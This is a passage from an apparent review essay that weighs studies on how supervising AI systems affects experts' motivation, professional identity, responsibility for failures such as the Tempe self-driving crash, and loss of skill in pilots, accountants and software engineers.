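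The researchers introduced all six changes at once, and the tutors used them for only about three weeks. No comparison group kept the old software. The study therefore can't show how much each change contributed to the higher mastery scores, or whether the scores would have risen anyway.

Letting supervisors choose their conversations was the most popular change, but it also has a drawback that the study did not test. Supervisors who choose the conversations they find most interesting may never see errors in the dull ones. The employer would have to assign some conversations at random to find out whether supervisors are missing errors.

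### Why the tutors still doubted their impact

For two months, the tutors' comments did not change the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of their feedback before students used a version based on it. The researchers then revised the assistant once, using recurring themes from the comments, mainly instructing it to keep its explanations of context short and give away less in its hints. At least one tutor noticed the difference. But because the comments had been combined, tutors could hardly tell what their own had achieved, and later comments led to no further revision.

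The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One saw a problem in one conversation and its opposite in the next, and another wanted more guidance so that they would all be "on the same page". Even frequent updates would not have shown the tutors that they were doing well, because what one considered an improvement, another could consider a mistake. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show supervisors where they disagree, but someone in charge has to decide how the machine should behave.

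Eight people are enough to show that a problem of this kind exists, but not how common it is. Only half of these students had tutored before, and all kept teaching alongside the new duty. Long-standing experts who gave up most of their own cases to review a machine's might lose more motivation, because they would no longer have the rewarding part of the job. On the other hand, many experts have clearer standards to work with. A radiologist can in principle learn whether a patient had cancer, while nobody could tell the tutors for certain what the ideal hint was.

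### Does AI take over the enjoyable work?

The hopeful prediction about paperwork assumes that machines take over the tedious part of a job. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from their occupations, for instance on how happy a task made them and how much freedom it gave them. They then had the language model GPT-4o imitate the workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks, and compared tasks that AI is likely to affect with tasks it is less likely to affect, judging by patents.

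Tasks that AI is likely to affect scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. Those it is less likely to affect involved more personal contact, attending to emotions and building relationships. One affected task is drafting the first layout of a design, which a model can now do for an art director to refine. If this pattern is right, AI will often affect the parts of a job that people would most like to keep.

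The finding about new ideas and creativity is the weakest of the seven differences, and the only one the researchers did not confirm when they used only the human ratings. GPT-4o's ratings typically differed from the workers' by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, only slightly more than the workers differed from one another. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias would not. A model biased toward rating creative computer work as both enjoyable and exposed to AI could produce a difference that the workers would not report. Even a slight bias could matter, because the researchers counted differences as small as a tenth of a point.

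The results for happiness and freedom are more reliable, but they concern tasks that AI could affect, which employers may not have handed over to it. An art director who asks a model for ten rough layouts and develops one of them may enjoy the work as much as before. The study also did not ask anyone how a task felt after AI was introduced.

### Letting the machine have the ideas

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT the next. They randomly assigned the students to three groups for the second day. In the first group, ChatGPT produced the idea, the outline and the text, and the students could only accept or reject its output. In the second, the students devised the idea and the outline, and ChatGPT wrote the story. In the third, the students worked with ChatGPT throughout.

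Students who could only approve were less satisfied than those in the other two groups. They rated the flexibility of the process 4.31 out of 7, down from 5.10 when they wrote alone. In essays about the experience, they expressed less pride in their story, and some were "far from proud" of it. The other groups reported no comparable drop in flexibility and rated several aspects of the process higher than when they had written alone. Keeping the ideas didn't take them more time.

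These results have several limitations. The differences between groups were not statistically significant when Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each group's flexibility rating had changed since the first day. All the students also wrote alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Students in the approving group were not allowed to suggest any ideas, a stricter rule than most workplaces have. ChatGPT 3.5 was also far weaker than current models, and approving a flat story is less pleasant than approving a good one. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the dissatisfaction to persist with better models, because they attribute it to a desire for creative control. They add that approval may suit routine tasks that nobody enjoys.

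The students who devised their own stories but left nearly all of the writing to ChatGPT did as well as those who worked with it throughout. So people may feel that work is theirs without doing most of it, as long as they make the choices that shape it. A clinician who sets the aims of a treatment and lets software calculate the plan might likewise feel more involved than one who only receives the finished plan.

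### The task that comes after

*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments, with about 3,500 participants, in which Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people go back to working without AI. Some participants used ChatGPT for a first task, such as writing a performance review, and then did a different task without it. Others did both tasks unaided. Among those who had used ChatGPT, intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and boredom rose by 20%. These percentages are based on questionnaire answers and don't measure how hard people worked.

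The drop occurred when people moved on to the unaided task, so the experiments are more relevant to experts who alternate between working with and without a machine, as many endoscopists do, than to those who supervise one all day.

The cause is uncertain. Braun reports that the researchers blamed the feeling of not being fully in charge. But their own article, *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, says that people's sense of control recovered when they returned to working alone. If a lack of control were the whole explanation, motivation should have recovered too. A contrast effect fits better. ChatGPT had done the most demanding thinking in the first task, and ordinary writing may have seemed tedious by comparison. If so, the effect might wear off after an hour or two of unaided work, but the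 experiments were too short to test this.

### From volunteers to professionals

The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions in the drone and ChatGPT experiments, so the results are good evidence that the way people work with a machine can change their motivation within an hour. They are much weaker evidence about motivation over a career, because an online participant writing a Facebook post for an experiment has little invested in it, while a radiologist has trained for years and reads scans day after day.

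This difference could make the effect on professionals larger or smaller. They probably enjoy the skilled part of their work more than volunteers enjoy writing an email, so they have more to lose when a machine takes over. But they also have patients, colleagues and a salary to motivate them, and they can often rearrange their work in ways an experiment forbids. The effect on the drone watchers grew over ten short videos, and nobody knows whether it would have kept growing for months or levelled off by the next day. The tutors' experience suggests that time alone doesn't solve the problem, at least while people get little feedback.

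### Relief and its limits

Most evidence of gains in motivation comes from people who work with AI but still make decisions, so it concerns assistance rather than supervision. *The New Social Image*, a 2026 paper on AI in the workplace, reviews earlier research in which jobs became more meaningful when AI acted as a teammate and less meaningful when it acted as a superior. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found work more satisfying when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to moderately higher engagement, partly because people found their work more meaningful and felt more confident in their creativity. People who already like their jobs may be quicker to take up AI, which could explain part of this link.

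Some supervisors also report gains, such as the Oxfordshire bus drivers' pride. Several of the tutors valued what they learned from the assistant's conversations, and one used them to reflect on how to help students. However, Faas and colleagues point out that supervisors who learn their craft from a machine may become less able to judge it independently.

*The New Social Image* describes employees who handed simple tasks to AI and spent more of their time giving emotional support. They found the support meaningful, but they had lost their "take-a-breather" tasks, and the remaining work felt psychologically heavy. Simple tasks can evidently serve as rest, so a job reduced to its most important parts may be more meaningful but also more tiring.

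The benefit also depends on what employers do with the time saved. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of the research, notes that AI can free people from routine work but can also raise expectations about their output. A doctor whose software writes the notes may enjoy the job more if the time saved goes to talking with patients, but may be no more satisfied if the hospital uses it to book more appointments.

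## How does supervising change professional identity and responsibility?

Experts often define themselves by the decisions they make, so a machine that takes over those decisions can change how they see themselves, even if they keep their job and salary. Experienced loan consultants at a German bank felt reduced to data entry, while newcomers to the same job felt promoted. Some cancer specialists feared becoming bystanders. But supervisors usually remain responsible for the result, and they sometimes take most of the blame for failures that others helped cause. Most of the evidence about identity comes from interviews, which show how people feel but not how common the feeling is.

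### Loan consultants who no longer decide

*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) examines a large banking group where an AI system had taken over decisions on private loans of up to $100,000. An earlier version only made recommendations, which consultants could ignore. Since 2017, the system has approved or rejected each application and set the terms. Consultants enter the customer's details and explain the result, but they can't change it or see how the system reached it, so they have less authority than most supervisors.

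In 2019 the researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the system's supplier. Consultants who used to decide on loans remembered themselves as problem solvers who made customers' dreams come true. One compared the old role to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Another now felt "more like a data entry assistant".

Some of the loss was relative to other staff, because the system allowed the bank to move people from the reception and service desks into loan consulting after a short training course. These new consultants gained a title and duties they would not have qualified for before, and they liked some features the veterans resented. One was glad that the decision was final because it prevented long arguments with rejected customers. Another pointed out that consultants who don't make the decision can't really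 make mistakes. Both groups had the same job description and tasks, so their reactions depended heavily on their previous jobs.

The experienced consultants defended their standing in several ways. They used the system's alerts to approach customers early, for instance when someone applied for a loan at another bank. They put more effort into selling savings plans and other products. They also stressed that they could still advise a customer if the system went down, and doubted that the newcomers could.

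Some consultants went further and falsified entries to get around the system, which they had no legitimate way to overrule. The system turned down people who had only recently moved to Germany, but it didn't always verify the dates, so a consultant could change one year of residence to two and get an approval. The supplier could detect this and usually tolerated it from a single consultant, but it intervened when it found a cluster in one branch.

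The newcomers had their own ways of appearing competent. They referred disappointed customers to the system's decision, read its explanations aloud, and asked the supplier questions by live chat so that their colleagues wouldn't notice what they didn't know. These tactics worked less well when a customer wanted the real reason for a rejection.

The consultants may have lost a role that they valued but did not perform especially well. The bank had blamed its high default rate on their inconsistent judgments, and defaults fell after the system took over. The interviews took place only after the change, so the veterans may have remembered the old job as better than it was. German labour law often prevents employers from dismissing people or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks. In a country without that protection, fear of losing income might matter more than identity.

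Strich and colleagues contrast the consultants with librarians studied by Nelson and Irwin. The librarians first disparaged internet search engines, then began to use them and redefined their profession to include them. The consultants couldn't do the same, because the system left them nothing to master. If that explains the difference, experts who can correct a machine's work should find it easier to redefine their role.

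### A year in radiation oncology

Ehsan and colleagues followed cancer specialists who could change or reject what their planning software produced, yet some felt that their role was shrinking. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, seven dosimetrists (who draw up the treatment plans) and eight hospital administrators. Their experience ranged from two to 24 years. Over 12 months, the researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked.

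The study contains several kinds of evidence, and they differ in strength.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Planning became 15% faster and plans slightly better | Measured |
| A dosimetrist who normally drafted three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two | Observed, and confirmed by her in an interview |
| Dosimetrists became slower at planning without the software | Reported by at least three of them, plus an informal exercise |
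| Intuition became duller and approval too quick | Reported by participants |
| Specialists feared becoming bystanders in their own practice | Reported by participants |

During a workshop, Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of dosimetrists to create a treatment plan from scratch. They managed it, but it took them longer than it used to and made them uncomfortable. This informal exercise comes closest to a test of skill. The researchers call the change deskilling, but they had not timed the same people on a comparable case before the software arrived. Even in colonoscopy, where researchers did measure performance without AI, the results conflict.

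The observed dosimetrist shows how approval can replace independent work without visible harm. She found the software's plan good enough and skipped some of her usual "tinkering". No errors followed, and the plans stayed within acceptable limits. Nobody counted how often a third or fourth plan used to be better, so it is unclear whether she was wrong to stop early.

Early on, participants called the software a teammate or an assistant. As the months went by, some began to fear becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers", and one physicist worried that managers would come to see clinicians as expensive supervisors for the AI. They worried less about losing their jobs than about having little left to do that required their training. Not everyone felt this way. One senior oncologist ignored the software's plan for a dying patient with unusual anatomy, and said such cases were a reminder of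 why intuition matters. A few participants regularly made a plan by hand to stay in practice.

The researchers describe a steady progression from early optimism through fading skill to a loss of identity. They illustrate it with a comic strip based on participants' drawings. Each stage combines frames by different people, so the strip doesn't show that any one clinician went through the whole sequence.

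The workshops may also have spread the worry. In one, a discussion about losing clinical instinct led participants to recall near misses they had never connected with fading skills. They may have recognised a real pattern or fitted old memories to a new explanation. It is also unclear how many people shared each concern. The paper attributes some quotations to physicists numbered 13 and 14 but lists only 12 participants.

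### Seeing colleagues' reasons

When clinicians said they were accepting plans without knowing why the software had proposed them, the researchers added a display next to the software's dose predictions. The display showed who had done what in a case, when, and why. Clinicians could hide their names, and the hospital's managers had no access to the records.

The display could supply facts that the software didn't have, such as a foreign patient's visa that might limit how long treatment could last. Participants said that such notes helped them judge when to distrust a plan, and that seeing colleagues override the software made them notice their own quick approvals. Seeing these overrides also affected how they saw themselves. One physicist enjoyed watching colleagues step in where the AI failed because it was reassuring to be "still needed".

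The team also used the records to fend off a staff cut. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. Clinicians therefore had good reason to value the display, and to praise it to researchers, whether or not it made them more careful.

The display's effect on clinicians' work is uncertain because the researchers did not compare clinicians who had it with clinicians who didn't. The timing suggests that it did not quickly resolve concerns about lost skill. Participants were already reviewing its records in the third workshop, in month six, but by month nine at least three dosimetrists said they had become worse at planning by hand. Without the display, they might have felt that their skills had declined even more.

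### The feeling of causing an outcome

A specialist who feels like a bystander has lost some of what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome through one's own actions. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested how automation affects this feeling in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Their 13 participants came from a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in flying.

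Each participant supervised a simulated aircraft and had to change its heading when another aircraft appeared on its path. The researchers varied how much the computer did:

- The participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it.
- The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
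- The computer did everything, and the participant watched.

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated the delay each time. After nine trials at each level, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

The time estimates were an indirect measure of the sense of agency. People generally perceive the interval between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. This is called intentional binding. If automation weakens the sense of agency, the interval should seem longer.

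With each step towards full automation, participants judged the delays to be longer and felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre. Automation made a significant difference to the time estimates at every delay except the shortest.

The first three levels are the most informative because participants always finished by pressing the same button. Their feeling of having caused the manoeuvre depended on the choosing and entering that came before that press. This suggests that an "approve" button won't by itself make an expert feel like the author of a decision. The fully automatic level is harder to compare because participants had no button to press and timed the delay from a light and a sound.

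The estimates might also be longer because a wait can seem longer to someone who has had little to do. The ratings don't have that problem, but participants could easily guess the expected result. And a brief session with laypeople can't show how a captain feels after 20 years. A captain who planned the route may well feel responsible for everything the autopilot does along it.

In this experiment, people felt less agency because they had in fact contributed less. In a workplace, that becomes a problem if everyone else still holds the supervisor responsible for the whole result.

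### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this mismatch between blame and control after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing its cooling water. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and the indicator they used instead was misleading. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter that started the accident.

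In another example, the pilots of Air France flight 447 held the nose too high and stalled the aircraft, but the warning system made it harder for them to understand what was happening. At extreme angles, the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the speed sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on this model, but not yet on this aircraft. News reports nevertheless focused on the crew.

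Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to both accidents but objects to treating them as the whole explanation. Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its display had indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose, so they repeated the treatment. The technicians had almost no means of knowing about the fault, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

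This counterexample suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when they visibly did something wrong. But Elish chose a few famous cases to illustrate a concept, so these cases can't show how often people take blame that belongs elsewhere.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and described it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

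The car, travelling at about 45 miles per hour, detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from roughly 110 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency once a crash was unavoidable, and had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber relied instead on the operator, who was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

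According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. It cited weak state oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as further contributing factors. Fortune (2019) adds that Uber had gone from two safety drivers per car to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

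The legal consequences were much more one-sided. Elish recounts that soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the operator might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the court gave her three years of supervised probation.

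The case fits Elish's concept in that the investigators named several parties whose choices had contributed to the death, but only the person in the car faced a criminal court. It fits less well on control, because the operator had a steering wheel, a brake and a view of the road. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. In experiments, drivers take just under three seconds on average to resume control. The car's sensors may have detected Herzberg before a person could have seen her in the dark, but someone watching the road would still have had much more than one second.

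It is harder to decide how far complacency excuses the operator. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Some Google employees had fallen asleep while supervising an early self-driving car in 2012 and 2013, so a company that left one person alone to watch a mostly reliable car could have foreseen a lapse. People can't fully prevent their thoughts from drifting during a dull task, but Fortune reports that this operator was watching a video. The research on vigilance supports a good excuse for someone who reacts late while staring at the road, but a much weaker one for someone who picks up a phone.

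### What a supervisor can answer for

The main reply to Elish is that supervisors accept a duty. A safety driver agrees to watch the road in return for pay, and everyone else on the road depends on her to do so. If the known effects of automation excused every lapse, a human supervisor would offer the public little protection. The operator can be at fault for not watching, and the company can also be at fault for relying on a single person to watch without making sure that she did.

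Supervisors have this duty only as far as they are able to carry it out. The German consultants could reasonably be held responsible for a false date they had typed in themselves, but not for a bad loan that the system had approved on correct information, since they had no power to stop it. The nuclear operators could act but had misleading information, which partly excuses them, while the operator in Tempe had both the information and the controls.

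Responsibility is less clear for clinicians who approve treatment plans. They have the authority to refuse a plan, but one participant in the radiotherapy study admitted to accepting the AI's suggestions with "no idea" why it had made them. Such a clinician may be at fault for signing, but the hospital shares the fault if it leaves too little time to check plans properly or discourages clinicians from refusing them. When participants discussed who is legally responsible if the AI fails, one administrator said anyone held responsible would need a veto "without retaliation".

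### Expertise in directing AI

Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, interpret the supervisor's responsibility as a promise. Someone who hands over AI-produced work promises that it will do what the recipient needs, that they will repair it if it doesn't, and that they will make amends if the failure was their fault. This commits the expert to more than a signature does, and it gives them a role even when they didn't do the work themselves.

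A philosopher and an AI practitioner argue that the supervisory role is producing a new kind of expertise, which they call orchestration expertise. They define it as the ability to guide AI systems, judge their output and take responsibility for it, even when the supervisor couldn't have produced it alone. In their account, experts first recognise that their old skills are no longer enough, then learn through practice where the AI is reliable, and finally rethink which tasks and products their field still needs.

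Their main evidence is one of their clients, anonymised as "Maya", an accountant with 15 years of experience at a restaurant chain. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data analysis program she had never used. At first she pasted in code from ChatGPT, and nothing worked. She made progress when she started asking it which steps to take instead of telling it to do the job. She also checked every result against her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts, so she noticed when the AI returned figures for a whole year instead of the days she had asked for. When she got stuck on the structure of her data, a finance professional in an online group showed her how he had solved the same problem.

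Maya's story makes it plausible that experts can learn to direct work that they couldn't do alone, but it is weak evidence for a new form of expertise. One of the authors led the project, and they report no independent test of her work. She is also a single success, and they don't describe comparable clients who failed. By their own account, she reaches only the first two stages. Their examples for the third are a software engineer's account of an app that AI had made unnecessary, and IKEA, which retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers as design advisers when a chatbot took over routine questions. The IKEA workers moved to work that the chatbot didn't do, so we can learn little from their case about skill in directing AI.

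Much of what Maya did well was ordinary accounting. She could catch the AI's errors because she already knew roughly what the figures should be and had reliable records to compare them with. She could not check the code this way, so she might miss a fault that left today's totals correct. A radiation oncologist has no single correct answer to compare a treatment plan with, because several plans may be acceptable for one patient.

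The concept is also broad. Rousse and Scapini apply it to an eight-year-old who made a song in an afternoon with ChatGPT and a music generator. They don't claim that she had a composer's skill, but a concept that covers both her and Maya doesn't yet separate expertise from merely using the tools. A better test would be to give the same flawed AI output to two groups of accountants with equal experience in their field, only one of them practised in directing AI. If the practised group found more errors, they would have a skill beyond accounting.

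AI added a task to Maya's job that she could never have done before, while the loan consultants and the cancer specialists gave up part of a task that had defined them. It is easier to welcome a new role when the old one is still there. Rousse and Scapini doubt that Maya's new role will last. They think directing AI may be only a stage on the way to fuller automation, and that companies may be cutting the junior jobs in which people like Maya learned what a correct result looks like.

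## Who notices that skill is being lost, and does it matter?

Experts can lose a skill without anyone noticing, because the machine keeps the results good until someone has to work without it. Staff at one accounting firm discovered how much they had forgotten only after their managers removed the software that did the work. The loss does little harm if nobody will need the skill again, but people who are still responsible for the result usually do. A trial with software engineers raises a separate concern that newcomers who let AI do the work may never learn the skill.

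### Why the loss stays hidden

When a person and a machine produce a result together, its quality doesn't show what the person could do alone. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and their scores with AI had overstated what they could do without it. Logic puzzles are very different from professional work, but an employer who judges staff by what they produce with AI could easily overestimate their skill in the same way.

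Airlines test how well pilots fly without automation, but Ebbatson found that a pilot can pass the licence check and still fly poorly by hand. Most professions have no such check, and employers learn how well people work unaided mainly when a system goes down. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." But discomfort is a poor measure of skill, since an uneasy doctor may perform as well as ever.

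Experts can't reliably fill this gap by judging themselves. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians*, a systematic review, states that doctors assess their own performance inaccurately. However, *Enhancing nursing and other healthcare professionals' knowledge of childhood sexual abuse* cites a 2006 review of 17 studies, which found that doctors' self-ratings rose with their observed competence in seven areas. Even so, a doctor who correctly ranks themselves above a colleague may not notice that both of them have got worse.

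In the theoretical paper *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI makes people lose skill faster without their noticing. They noted that little research had examined how AI assistants affect their users' cognitive skills.

### Thirty airline pilots

Gillen, an airline captain, compared what 30 pilots at US airlines thought of their skill with how they flew. They flew five manoeuvres in a simulator, without a briefing and using only raw instrument data: a takeoff, an instrument approach, a holding pattern, a missed approach and an engine failure during takeoff. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline pilot's licence and 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected.

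The average grades for all five manoeuvres fell below the licence standard, ranging from less than 2.4 for the holding pattern to 3.2 for the takeoff. Yet every pilot agreed, 53% of them strongly, that they could fly a takeoff, an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data. Gillen concludes that the pilots had a false sense of confidence.

This goes somewhat further than their answers allow. The pilots said they could fly the manoeuvres, not that they would meet the licence standard, and 79% agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined. They seem to have known that they were rusty without knowing how rusty. (Gillen had no earlier grades for them, so the study can't show how far they had really declined.)

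One reason may be that they overestimated how much they practised. Most said they often practised basic instrument skills, and 80% strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But the survey had no question about whether they had the flight director on. A pilot who follows its steering cues is flying by hand, but gets little practice in working out where to steer.

### Seven years with accounting software

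*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a loss of skill that went unnoticed for years. In 2008, a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees introduced software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. These assets lose value over time, which accountants record as depreciation. In the firm's country, a client's accounts and tax return can show different amounts of depreciation, and someone has to track the difference from year to year.

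The software did the calculations, tracked changes in the law and produced finished tax reports. The accountants entered the data and remained legally responsible for the reports, so their role was close to approving the software's work. The researchers identify three ways the work had required the accountants' attention, all of which weakened.

| Part of the work | What it required | What happened with the software |
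|---|---|---|
| Following the calculation | Matching depreciation in the accounts and the tax return | Accountants rarely opened the function that explained the software's steps |
| Keeping up with the rules | Knowing current tax law | One accountant took outside courses and taught the others, one of whom often tuned out |
| Checking the result | Examining reports before they went to the tax office | Accountants sent reports unexamined and pasted in the software's suggested replies to queries |

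Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with feedback loops. Accountants who work through cases attentively become more skilled, which makes the task easier, but only slowly. The software made the task easier immediately, so the accountants relied on it instead. Because it rarely made mistakes, they came to assume that all was well and paid less attention. Their skill faded, which made the task harder to do by hand and the software harder to give up.

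Another feedback loop involved the managers. The software saved time and caused no visible problems, so they saw no reason to insist on training or test anyone's knowledge. This gave the accountants even less reason to maintain their skills. The researchers compare this to drinking coffee when tired, which works quickly but draws attention away from the need for better sleep.

In 2015, managers replaced the software, which had never broken down, to simplify the firm's computer systems. They didn't realise how much the accountants depended on it. The accountant who had taught the others left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because the old software had always done it. One accountant said that they "kind of didn't even know" the software did such things.

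The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier, who traced the errors and produced correct reports. The accountants relearned the work by studying the old software's manual and the tax rules, and by attending workshops and compulsory training. By mid-2017, the researchers saw a clear improvement.

The sequence of events is fairly certain, but the loops are an interpretation. The researchers interviewed 16 people, all after the software had gone, and only four of them had lost skill themselves. Nobody tested the accountants before or after the change. Two of those who struggled had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never known the work as well as a longer-serving colleague. The researchers count this as skill erosion too, but it is closer to never-skilling. A refresher course might be enough for someone who has forgotten the rules, but these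 two had to learn some of them for the first time.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills are not worth keeping. Tanner reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, once worried that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen to fix a complication. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without an open operation.

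This account comes from one surgeon, gives no case numbers, and refers to "many" complications, not all. It also benefits from hindsight. While open surgery was still the only remedy for a complication, patients depended on a skill that new surgeons were no longer learning. People who decide to let a skill go are betting that the technology will improve before the last people who have it retire.

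Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish obsolete skills from essential ones. Typing has made joined-up handwriting largely obsolete, and keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. A skill remains essential if people are accountable for a task but no longer understand it well enough to respond when the automation fails.

A person most needs to keep the skill when they are still accountable for the result, the machine can fail or disappear, and nobody else could step in soon enough.

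| Skill | Is the person accountable? | Can the machine fail or disappear? | Could someone else step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an airliner by hand | Yes | Yes | Only the other pilot |
| Working out depreciation | Yes | Yes, managers can replace it | Yes, outside consultants, if the reports can wait |
| Opening the abdomen | Yes | Yes, keyhole surgery may not be able to fix a complication | Only if a surgeon with the skill is close by |

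By this test, the accountants' skill mattered less than a pilot's, because the firm had time to find help. It didn't need every accountant to be an expert, but it was unwise to depend on only one expert. The researchers also point out that relying on outsiders gives the supplier more bargaining power.

The loss of a skill can matter to an organisation even when it doesn't matter to the person who lost it. The loan consultants at the German bank no longer decided on loans, so they could do their new job without being able to judge applicants, but the bank still needed someone who could tell whether the system was lending sensibly.

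People can also be accountable for work without keeping every part of the skill. An accountant could responsibly sign a report without calculating each figure by hand, as long as they knew which figures should be there. The accountants at the firm had lost some of that knowledge too, so they didn't notice the missing step.

### Newcomers who learn with AI

Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills that later operators would never acquire. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a small part of this concern in a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic. They recruited 52 software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

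The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All of them could read instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. They then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant group had worked about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

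The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which anyone supervising AI-written code has to do. The engineers without AI probably got more practice at this during the tasks. They ran into a median of three errors and had to resolve them, compared with one error for those with AI.

Nobody in the trial knew Trio beforehand, so it measured learning rather than loss of skill. Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills* calls the participants mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The trial didn't test whether AI had weakened what they already knew about programming. It also lasted only about an hour, and the gap might have closed after a few weeks of using Trio at work. On the other hand, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which do more of the work themselves, to impair learning further.

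The trial also illustrates how such a shortfall can escape a manager. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. Judged by their finished code, the people who had learned less would have looked better. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, describes such people as "basically borrowing skills from the AI" in Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

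The engineers with AI reported learning less, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they answered after the quiz, which may have shown them the gaps.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
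| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

These groups are tiny. The participants also chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions and might have scored well anyway.

Other trials have conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised the later unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both cases, people did better if they asked for explanations or hints than if they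 asked for finished text or solutions. Whether AI helps or impairs learning may depend on whether people still do the thinking.

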